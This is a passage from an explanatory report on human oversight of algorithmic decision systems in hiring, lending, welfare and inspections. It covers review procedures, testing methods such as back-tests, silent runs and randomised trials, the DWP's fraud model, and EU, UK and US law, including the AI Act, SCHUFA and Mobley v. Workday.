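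If a reviewer's manager blames her for an override that goes wrong but not for a bad recommendation she followed, her safest choice is to follow the system even when she thinks it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says that reviewers can use their authority only if they don't fear the consequences. Targets can have the same effect as blame. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check debts that software had calculated by comparing welfare recipients' reported income with tax data. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued. Managers can still hold reviewers responsible for their record over many cases and for ignoring the procedure.

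### Three procedures

An employer has 400 applicants for a job and can interview 20. A recruiter reads 40 applications at six minutes each, which takes four hours.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The recruiter gets the 30 highest-ranked applications and 10 random others, in mixed order and without scores. | Judgement. The ten may reveal good applicants whom the ranking misses. |
| She rates each on the same job requirements and saves her ratings. | Indirect evidence. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, but reading CVs is a different task. |
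| She then sees the system's scores and corrects any facts that the software took wrongly from the CV. | Evidence from other tasks supports deciding first. The rest is judgement. |
| If her rating and the score differ widely, a colleague rates the application without seeing either. | Judgement. |
| She gives a reason, based on a job requirement, for each override. "Not a good fit" doesn't count. | Evidence that free discretion can do harm, but not that this rule prevents it. |

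The employer still rejects 360 people on the ranking alone. If the recruiter rates several of the ten randomly chosen applicants highly, the employer should read more of the other applications or stop using the ranking.

The lender has 1,000 applications a day and 12 hours of officers' time.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software looks for unusual or contradictory facts and refers those applications whatever their score. | Judgement, because confidence alone misses such errors. |
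| Officers also get the applications on which a review adds most, and 20 random ones, up to 120 in total. | Evidence from eye photographs and fact-checking supports dividing the cases. The lender needs its own data to set the limits. |
| The officer corrects facts, decides and records how sure she is before seeing the score. | Evidence from other tasks supports deciding first. |
| She sees the recalculated risk, how many past loans it rests on and which facts the model used. | Judgement. |
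| She can refuse against the recommendation if she documents a new fact and the applicant has a chance to respond. To approve against it, she also needs a second officer's agreement. | Arithmetic for the lender's profit, judgement about fairness. |
| If the queue is full, the system decides the applications on which a review adds least, except those with contradictory facts, which wait. | Judgement. |

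City inspections differ from hiring and finance because the visit itself reveals whether the prediction was right. A manager reviews the list and decides which restaurants to visit first.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The system sorts each inspector's own list of restaurants by predicted risk. | Evidence from simulations with Chicago's data, though not from real schedules. |
| The manager adds facts the model lacks, such as yesterday's complaint about rats, and can move any restaurant up. | Judgement. Moving one up delays others by only a short time. |
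| To postpone a high-risk visit, she records a reason and sets a new date. | Judgement, because a violation that nobody looks for leaves no record. |
| She keeps one visit in ten for restaurants chosen at random. | Strong statistical reasons, but the share is a judgement. |
| Inspectors don't see the score until they have filed their report. | Evidence from radiology that a wrong suggestion can mislead experts. Nobody appears to have tested it on restaurant inspectors. |

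## What should an organisation test before and after it adopts a system?

Reviewers who follow a good procedure can still miss problems that show up only across many cases. Suppose 40 hiring managers each check 25 applications a month, and a software update raises the share of CVs with misread employment dates from 0.5% to 3%. Each manager now sees such an error in about half of all months, and few would think it worth reporting. Across all 1,000 applications, the errors rise from about 5 a month to 30, which is far too many to be chance. The organisation can see this rise only if someone counts the errors across all the managers.

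Group differences are just as hard for one manager to see. If the software passes 30% of men and 25% of women, a manager with 25 applications will notice nothing unusual. The company has 12,000 applications over a year, enough to be sure that the gap is not due to chance. Drift is even harder for a reviewer to notice, because each month looks much like the last.

### Deciding what would be good enough

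An organisation should write down what it wants from a system before it sees a vendor's results. Otherwise it may end up choosing whichever measure makes the product look good. The employer in the earlier resignation example might write this (the numbers are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which employees a senior manager talks to about their plans |
| Outcome | The employee resigns within 12 months |
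| Current practice | Managers name people they expect to leave, and 18% of those people do |
| Acceptable result | At least 25% of flagged employees leave, and the list includes at least half of all leavers |
| Groups | The same limits for men and women, and for full-time and part-time staff |
| Who approves | A director who did not choose the vendor |

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends a written test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance.

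The employer then asks the vendor for evidence. When the ICO audited suppliers of recruitment AI, it found that some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools, usually under vague contracts that, according to the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*, seemed deliberately broad or left recruiters in the dark. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* advises employers to ask suppliers about bias testing. "Have you tested for bias?" is too easy to answer with yes, so the questions should be more specific:

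| Request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact outcome the developers trained on, and whose records they used | "Suitability" may mean earlier recruiters' choices |
| Precision, calibration and AUC on later data from a customer outside the training data | Results on the training data are too good |
| The number of cases with the outcome, overall and in each group | An AUC based on 20 leavers says little |
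| Results for every customer who tested it, including those who stopped using it | A vendor can pick its best customer |
| Notice of updates, and the right to keep the old version while testing the new one | A model can change after the employer has tested it |
| A copy of every score, with its date and model version | The employer can't check predictions it hasn't kept |

A vendor may have good reasons to keep its code secret, but they don't apply to most of these requests.

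### Back-testing on local records

The employer can run the model on its own staff records as they stood in an earlier January and see who left that year. To know how many cases it needs, it can use the usual formula for the margin of error of a percentage. For a margin of $d$ at 95% confidence, the number of cases is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected percentage. If the employer expects a precision of about 30% and wants to know it to within 5 points, it needs $1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 / 0.05^2 \approx 323$ flagged employees whose outcomes it knows. The result would then be roughly 25% to 35%, just enough to meet the written limit. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many cases, about 1,290.

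These must be flagged cases. The model in the example flags 1,350 of 10,000 employees, so one year of records is enough, even for separate estimates in four groups of equal size. A company with 800 employees would have about 108 flagged cases a year, so it would need three years of records. Estimating sensitivity requires more employees, because only leavers count. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points requires 246 leavers, or about 4,900 employees if 5% resign.

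A small company can accept a wider margin of error. With 81 flagged cases the margin is 10 points, which is too wide to distinguish 25% from 30% but narrow enough to reject a vendor's claim of 60%. The company should also back-test its current practice on the same people. Lenders and employers screening applicants can back-test only on the people they accepted, because they have no outcomes for the rest (the "selective labels" problem).

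### Running the system silently

In a silent run, the system scores real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see the scores. Hospitals have the most experience with this. *STEP* (2026), which describes a silent-trial system for pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

In a silent run, the model makes predictions on live cases but staff don't act on them. This can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for putting models into hospital records, gives two examples: a broken data link, and a model whose developers excluded patients using facts that aren't known when the prediction is made. A lender could make the second mistake by excluding loans that customers later cancelled. The model would look fine in a back-test, but in use it would also have to score those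 customers, because the lender can't know in advance who will cancel.

The run also gives the organisation its cleanest measure of the system's accuracy, because nobody can change the outcomes by acting on the scores.

Missing data, slow responses and an unexpected spread of scores show up within weeks, but the employer must wait a year for outcomes and a lender perhaps two. An employer can reasonably ignore resignation scores for a year, but it would be wrong for a city to withhold a prediction that a family's pipes are 90% likely to contain lead just to keep its test clean.

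Organisations need to retest a language model after any change that could affect its output, including vendors' updates. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that prompts and the documents a model draws on change too. An employer could keep a few hundred past applications as a fixed test set and run them again after each change.

### A trial with real decisions

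To learn how officers will use the scores, which a silent run can't show, the lender needs a trial in which they see the system's recommendation on a randomly chosen set of applications and not on the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that an organisation can tell from such a trial whether the recommendations reduce errors, even though nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

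Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each group:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 720 |
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 45 |
| Approved and repaid | 650 | 675 |

The recommendations prevented five bad approvals. The lender can't count the good applicants it refused, but because it assigned applications at random, both groups should contain about the same number of good applicants, $G$. Officers wrongly refused $G - 650$ of them without the recommendation and $G - 675$ with it, which is 25 fewer whatever the value of $G$. Adding the five bad approvals makes 30 fewer errors. A repaid loan earns £600 and a default loses £5,400, so the gain is £42,000.

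That gain could still be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from about 80 fewer errors per 1,000 applications to 20 more. The lender would need nearly 6,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of this size.

The same data give only a range for how the system would do alone, because the system might approve people whom the officers refused. The range can still be narrow enough to be useful. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in about half the cases. The judges agreed with it in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, but seeing it did not change their error rate. The tool alone did worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended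 cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A language model alone also did worse than the judges.

The method assumes that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. If an officer tells a borrower that the system rated him risky, the borrower may behave differently. An officer who sees scores on half her files may learn from them and judge the other half differently, which would hide part of the effect. The lender can avoid this second problem by showing some officers scores on all their files and other officers none, but then it needs many officers.

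When Penda, a chain of clinics in Kenya, introduced a language model that warns of possible mistakes, it assigned some clinicians to use the tool and others to work without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the tool also ran silently for the clinicians without it, so that Penda could see which warnings they would have received. Staff who watched the clinicians at work found that many clinicians' systems were too slow to deliver the advice in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

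A sensible order is therefore back-test, silent run, limited trial and wider use. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposal for a drug-sales forecasting tool, has nearly the same stages and returns the tool to an earlier one if it fails at any of them. It also recommends settling the users, products and review rules before the trial begins. After the trial, the lender could keep withholding the score on, say, 5% of reviewed files. It would then notice if officers stopped adding anything to the score, and the officers would keep some practice at judging applications without it. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

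### What a benefits department found when it kept checking

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers an unusually detailed public example of monitoring. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't cover their bills before the first payment. A model flags requests that may be fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to pay. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, these employees don't see the risk score or know that a model sent them the case. They also get randomly chosen low-risk requests mixed in with the flagged ones.

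This is good design, because reviewers can't simply agree with the model and the random cases can reveal fraud that it missed. DWP reports that flagged requests turned out to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a random sample. Outsiders can't tell from this ratio how much of the fraud the model finds, because that also depends on how many requests it flags, which DWP keeps secret. The share of all fraud that a model finds equals the ratio times the share of requests it flags, so a model that flags 2% of requests would find about 6% of the fraud, and one that flags 20% would find 58%.

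DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, compared how often the model flagged different groups and how often the flags were right.

| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
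| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |

DWP treats a ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable but is satisfied if both ratios move in the same direction, so it called the result for couples good. That test is too lenient. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 single claimants, 30 of them correctly. At the ratios for couples, it would flag 83 of 1,000 couples, only about 6 of them correctly. The model would flag fewer couples than single claimants but wrongly flag more of them, 77 compared with 70.

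A flag was about as likely to be right for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but in the same example non-UK nationals would get about 161 wrong flags per 1,000 requests. They may have made more fraudulent requests, or the model may have found a larger share of their fraud. The random sample could help distinguish these explanations if DWP published its results by nationality. In all these figures, "right" means that an employee refused the payment, so if an employee refused a flagged request out of prejudice, the flag would still count as right.

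DWP decided to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality, and to keep using it in the meantime. Critics worried about nationality in particular. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that DWP assured it, in confidential information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The authority took no further action. But a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality as an input, and DWP's own figures show that this one flagged them more often.

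The financial benefit is also smaller than "2.9 times" might suggest. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), Peter Schofield, then the department's most senior official, wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. He credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more. He also wrote that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud, so it could only estimate the annual amount at between zero and £60 million. The random low-risk cases are evidently not enough to produce a narrower estimate.

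### Checking the reviewers

The ICO recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them, but this log leaves out the errors that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers override 60 of 1,000 recommendations. An auditor checks all 60, plus a random 100 of the 940 that reviewers accepted, without knowing which were overridden. If 4 of the 100 are wrong, reviewers probably accepted about 38 wrong recommendations, though the number could be from 10 to 93.

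Overrides can also point to a fault in the model. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for hospitals, lists repeated overrides as something to monitor. If loan officers override 5% of all recommendations but 40% of those for seasonal workers, either the model or the officers are probably misjudging seasonal workers. The lender can compare outcomes to find out which.

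The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers get deliberately misleading information, like the planted errors described earlier. A lender should plant correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, all on fictional files, because a test with only wrong ones would miss the errors officers make by overriding correct recommendations. Suppose officers override 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 8 of 100 right ones. If the real system is right 95% of the time, those rates mean that for every 1,000 decisions they correct 30 errors and add 76.

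Staff should know that some files are fictional, but not which ones. Managers should use the results to improve the procedure before they use them to judge anyone.

### Random cases and what they cost

An organisation can look for what a system misses by checking a random sample of the cases it would pass over, but measuring rare errors takes a large sample. If a department checks 300 low-risk requests and finds three frauds, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. Among 100,000 such requests, that would be between 200 and 2,900 missed frauds.

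The ethics of choosing people at random depend on what happens to them. An employer that interviews ten randomly chosen applicants gives them an opportunity. A lender that approves applicants it would normally refuse helps those who repay but leaves others with debts they can't pay, so it should keep the loans small and exclude anyone who clearly can't afford one. A benefits department that checks randomly chosen claimants burdens people who have done nothing to invite suspicion. At DWP, legitimate claimants flagged by the model typically got their money a day later than those who weren't checked. A day's delay matters to someone who can't pay for food, but it is a much smaller burden than the full investigation that a proper test in Amsterdam would have required.

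The organisation can reduce the cost by giving people different chances of selection. The lender might approve at random one in 20 applicants just above its risk threshold, who cost it little, and one in 100 of the riskier ones. In its analysis, it then counts each loan in the first group as 20 and each in the second as 100. This works as long as everyone in the population the lender wants to learn about has some chance of selection. Refusing people at random would harm them without teaching the lender anything.

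### Limits that trigger repair or shutdown

Once an organisation depends on a system, it will find reasons to keep it running. It should therefore decide in advance which results would make it investigate or stop. These limits for a lender are invented:

| Measure | Investigate | Stop automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers late after three months, compared with the forecast | 25% more | 50% more |
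| Applications with a missing or contradictory input | 3% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations among audited acceptances | 3% | 8% |
| Wrong refusals in one group compared with another, from random approvals | 1.25 times | 2 times |

An organisation can use costs to help decide where to set the limits. In the earlier calibration example, some approved loans were unprofitable because the true risks were 50% higher than the scores. Lowering the threshold or recalibrating the model might be enough to fix that, but a broken data link may require stopping the system immediately.

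Setting limits on too many measures produces false alarms. With 20 measures that each have a 5% chance of crossing a limit by luck, the lender should expect an average of one false alarm a month. Small groups make false alarms more likely. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects monthly bias reviews. If an employer gets 60 male and 40 female applicants a month and a fair tool gives each applicant a 25% chance of passing, the impact ratio will still fall below 0.80 for one sex or the other in roughly half of months. When twelve months of figures are combined, the chance falls to about 3%. The employer can review the figures monthly but should judge the tool on a running total.

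The organisation also needs someone with the authority to stop the system, and something to replace it with. The ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* suggests giving general oversight to a steering group or committee. The ICO's toolkit recommends having a fall-back to use while developers fix the problem. A lender with 1,000 applications and 12 hours of officers' time a day can't return to manual review, so its fall-back may have to be the old scorecard, which it should keep in working order.

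DWP is now testing another model, which chooses existing Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department's new head said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Researchers say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. DWP could use that figure as a baseline and state, before the results arrive, how far the model must exceed it.

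Appeals also reveal errors, at no extra cost. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 20 win. At least 2% of the refusals were wrong, but the 50% success rate is weak evidence about the other 960, who may have had weaker cases or may not have known that they could appeal. The reasons appeals succeed are often more useful than the rate. If eight of the 20 successful appeals involve statements from the same bank, the software probably misreads that bank's statements. Appeals reveal only mistaken refusals, because nobody appeals against a mistaken approval. DWP has no separate appeals process for cases that its advances model flagged, so it can learn about the model from appeals only if it records which appeals followed a flag.

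### Who should watch what?

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that divides this work into layers. *Real-time oversight* deals with individual outputs, *systemic oversight* with patterns across many cases, and *compliance oversight* with legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people repeatedly monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, and they pass on problems they can't solve themselves.

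A completed template describes an employer whose software transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. The developers trained the software on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
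|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Transcription errors, sound quality and accents in each interview | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and shifts in scores for different groups | Warn the others, stop the software |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness problems | Warn the others, stop the software, propose a fix |

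Suppose an applicant's recording has a loud hum. The manager sees a warning, ignores the score of 41 and watches the interview herself. She reports the problem, but can't tell how common it is. The technician finds that non-native speakers' average score has fallen from 66 to 58 since the company changed its video provider, and stops the scoring. The compliance officer then has to decide what the company owes the applicants it has already rejected.

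The template is useful for finding gaps in responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, they noticed that two people officially shared a duty and each might leave it to the other. But in their example, overseers intervene at their own discretion, with no numerical limits, so the technician would have to decide whether a fall of eight points is enough to stop the software. The example also lists the future job performance of the people hired as an outcome but assigns nobody to measure it. The company could correct every transcription error without learning whether the scores predict who does the job well. An employer that uses the template should add numerical limits and outcome checks.

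The paper proposing the framework fills in its template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but does not measure whether using it prevents errors. It lists the evaluation of oversight among the open problems. A company with 40 offices could test the framework by introducing it in 20 of them, chosen at random. Auditors who don't know which offices use it would then count the wrong decisions in all 40.

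## What does the law require of the human role?

Some laws require a person to oversee a predictive system. Others restrict decisions only when no person takes a real part in them, which gives organisations a reason to add a person at the end of the process, whether or not that improves the decisions. The EU has both types of law, and both can apply to the same job or loan application.

### Which uses count as high-risk in the EU?

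The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems that it classes as *high-risk*. One route into that class is Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and welfare benefits. For the kinds of product described earlier, the list leads to roughly these results:

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk |
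| Predicting resignations | High-risk if managers use the scores to decide on pay, promotion or dismissal |
| Scoring a person who wants a mortgage | High-risk |
| Scoring a company that wants credit | Not high-risk |
| Detecting payment fraud | Not high-risk if that is the system's main purpose |
| Deciding who is entitled to welfare | High-risk |
| Choosing which restaurants to inspect | Not on the list |
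| Helping to run a water supply | High-risk only as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Banned if based only on profiling or personality traits, otherwise usually high-risk |

In hiring, the class is broad. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, explain in *AI Act Update* that it can include software that scores CVs for suitability, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It also covers software that gives shifts to the most punctual workers, but not software that allocates lunch breaks.

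The credit entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" or establish their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, according to the copy of the Act at SpringLex (2024). The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this exception as covering only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, so a lender can't take its credit model out of the high-risk class by adding a fraud check. The exception appears only in the credit entry, so on that wording a city couldn't rely on it for a system like Amsterdam's, which chose welfare applications to investigate.

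Lenders may first have to work out whether their models count as AI systems under the Act. DLA Piper says the Act's definition is still hard to apply in finance, where firms have used statistical models for many years. A lender could therefore have two models that do the same job and be unsure whether the Act covers the older one.

The EU AI Act covers city uses unevenly. AI systems used in water supply count as high-risk only if they are safety components, and *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, says this excludes systems that merely inform or optimise. A model like Flint's is hard to classify because a wrong prediction could leave a family drinking from a lead pipe, but the city used the model to schedule digs, not to run the water supply.

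Since February 2025, the EU has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Police may not, for instance, rate how likely residents are to commit burglary from their debts, jobs and family circumstances alone. They may still use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime, such as fingerprints at the scene. Forecasts like Geolitica's assess places rather than people, so the ban's wording doesn't cover them.

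### Adding a person does not change the class

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a system's class depends on the purpose for which the provider intends it, and human involvement can't change that purpose. Under the draft, a vendor therefore can't keep its ranking system out of the high-risk class by arguing that the ranking is only advice and a recruiter makes the decision. The law requires human oversight of systems in that class.

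A system on the list isn't high-risk if its task is minor, meaning that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The person's role can help show that a system's task is minor. Software that turns CVs into a standard format or finds duplicate applications could qualify. The Commission considers a specific recommendation or evaluation too close to the decision to count as preparation, so software that scores each applicant could not qualify.

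The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's performance at work, reliability or finances, and most of the hiring and consumer credit scores discussed so far do this. A vendor also can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into a harmless CV reader and a separate ranking tool, because the Commission would assess the two together.

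An employer that uses a general chatbot to rate CVs can take on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user. The European Commission notes in the general part of the draft that this can happen when the chatbot wasn't high-risk before and the employer changes its intended purpose to recruitment. The company behind the chatbot may also be responsible if it markets the product for almost any purpose, because a line in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses isn't enough to exempt it.

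The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a software vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published them by late November.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

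Awareness may not achieve much. In the European Commission's own experiment, discriminatory AI influenced the choices of HR and banking professionals even though they had been warned about it. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, although a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective unless somebody has checked. The article requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even then with exceptions.

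Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the measures they used in the instructions, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. This would help a buyer, but "appropriate" isn't a specific number, and how much the declaration helps depends heavily on which measure the provider picks. The resignation model with an AUC of 0.85 had a precision of 7.5% when only 1% of employees left, meaning that 7.5% of the employees it flagged actually left. If a provider accurately declared only the AUC, a manager might still expect most of the flagged employees to leave.

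Article 26 covers the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Poland's job advisers would not have had the necessary authority when their managers prohibited overrides, as some did at times. A reviewer with 43 seconds per application would probably lack the necessary support, though the Act sets no minimum time.

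Deployers must also monitor the system. Banks can meet this duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a system on the list makes or assists a decision about them, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using one at work.

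The duty to keep logs may not be enough for a proper back-test. Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. An employer that predicts resignations over 12 months but deletes its logs after seven could not compare the predictions with the outcomes. That period would be hard to justify as appropriate, but the employer might cite the six-month minimum to defend it.

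In *Better together?* (2025), the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi think the Act only partly supports the goals behind human oversight. They criticise how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on oversight at the organisational level. The division matters in practice because a provider can add a warning about automation bias to the screen, but the deployer sets the workload and decides whether a reviewer is penalised for an override.

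Language models make responsibility harder to divide because a third company is often involved. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software built on another firm's general-purpose model. The software's provider is responsible for compliance but may lack technical information that only the model's developer has. The employer then has even less information to use in overseeing the system.

### The new date

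These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The ban on individual crime prediction is already in force.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* can presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The remaining standards might settle how a provider should show that people can oversee a system effectively.

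Companies can't count on another delay. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards. It also says that if a system is in use before the date that applies to it, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could install a credit model in November 2027, leave the design alone and stay outside these rules for years. But according to the Commission's draft, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

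### When is a score itself the decision?

EU data protection law already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

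The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for companies to use the word "solely" as a loophole by having an employee approve every result. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA said the lender had made the decision, but the lender wouldn't have known how the score was calculated, so she could have ended up with nobody to ask.

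The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold, and loan officers refuse 990 of them. The Court didn't set a percentage, but on its reasoning the score probably determined the outcome in those cases, even though an officer signed every letter. If the officers had approved 400 of the 1,000 after looking at other evidence, the bank would have a much better argument that the officers made the decisions.

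This test measures influence, not accuracy. Officers may follow a score 99% of the time because it is accurate and they know they can't improve on it. That may be best for the bank's profits and for most borrowers, but it makes Article 22 more likely to apply. The bank should then provide the safeguards for automated decisions instead of asking officers to disagree more often just for appearances.

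The employer whose recruiter read only the top twenty of 400 applications hardly needs *SCHUFA* to see its problem.

People can't make much use of a right to contest a decision unless they know what to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

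A lender could, for example, tell an applicant that the model would have approved him if his existing debts had been €2,000 lower. If he paid off a €3,000 loan last month, he can see that the lender's records are out of date. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### The UK's test

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. So a recruiter's signature alone isn't meaningful involvement, particularly if the rest of the process consists of scoring applicants.

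The same law also lets organisations automate more. The strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, an organisation may decide without human involvement if it tells the people affected about the decision and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it.

The new rules often allow an employer like many of those in the ICO's study to keep its automatic shortlist. The employer would have to tell rejected applicants what happened and have someone ready to reconsider their cases. An employer that believes a human made the decision is unlikely to do this.

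### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. SR 26-2, the federal guidance on bank models, covers how banks challenge a model but doesn't require a person to review each loan. The best-known case on hiring software relies on older discrimination laws.

Derek Mobley says he was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, a large HR software vendor. He and other applicants allege that the software disproportionately screens out people who are over 40, Black or disabled. Workday denies this. It told HR Dive (2026) that its products focus on human decision-making and that its recruiting AI isn't trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

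No court has decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings so far concern which claims may go ahead:

| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mobley could notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim |
| March 2026 | Federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over *disparate impact*, meaning a practice that harms one group more even if nobody intended it |
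| June 2026 | Claims under California law could proceed, including for people outside the state, and so could a disability claim |

The first of these steps required little evidence, a "low bar" according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday can later try to show that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint claim. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the court narrowed the case in June. It dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add them.

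The case against Workday has continued even though its customers, not Workday, choose whom to hire. In 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, said the central question was whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on applicants over 40. She said evidence common to all those applicants could answer it, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. In June 2026 she accepted that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law for its own discrimination. If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, a vendor may not be able to shift responsibility to the recruiter who made the final decision.

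The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims. They would need to compare how the software treated similar applicants of different ages, because the number of rejections Mobley received can't show a difference by itself. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, which leaves more of that enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states.

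### State rules

California has two sets of rules that treat the human role differently. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, so having a human decision-maker doesn't exempt the employer. Employers must keep the related records for four years, which is long enough to compare most predictions with what happened.

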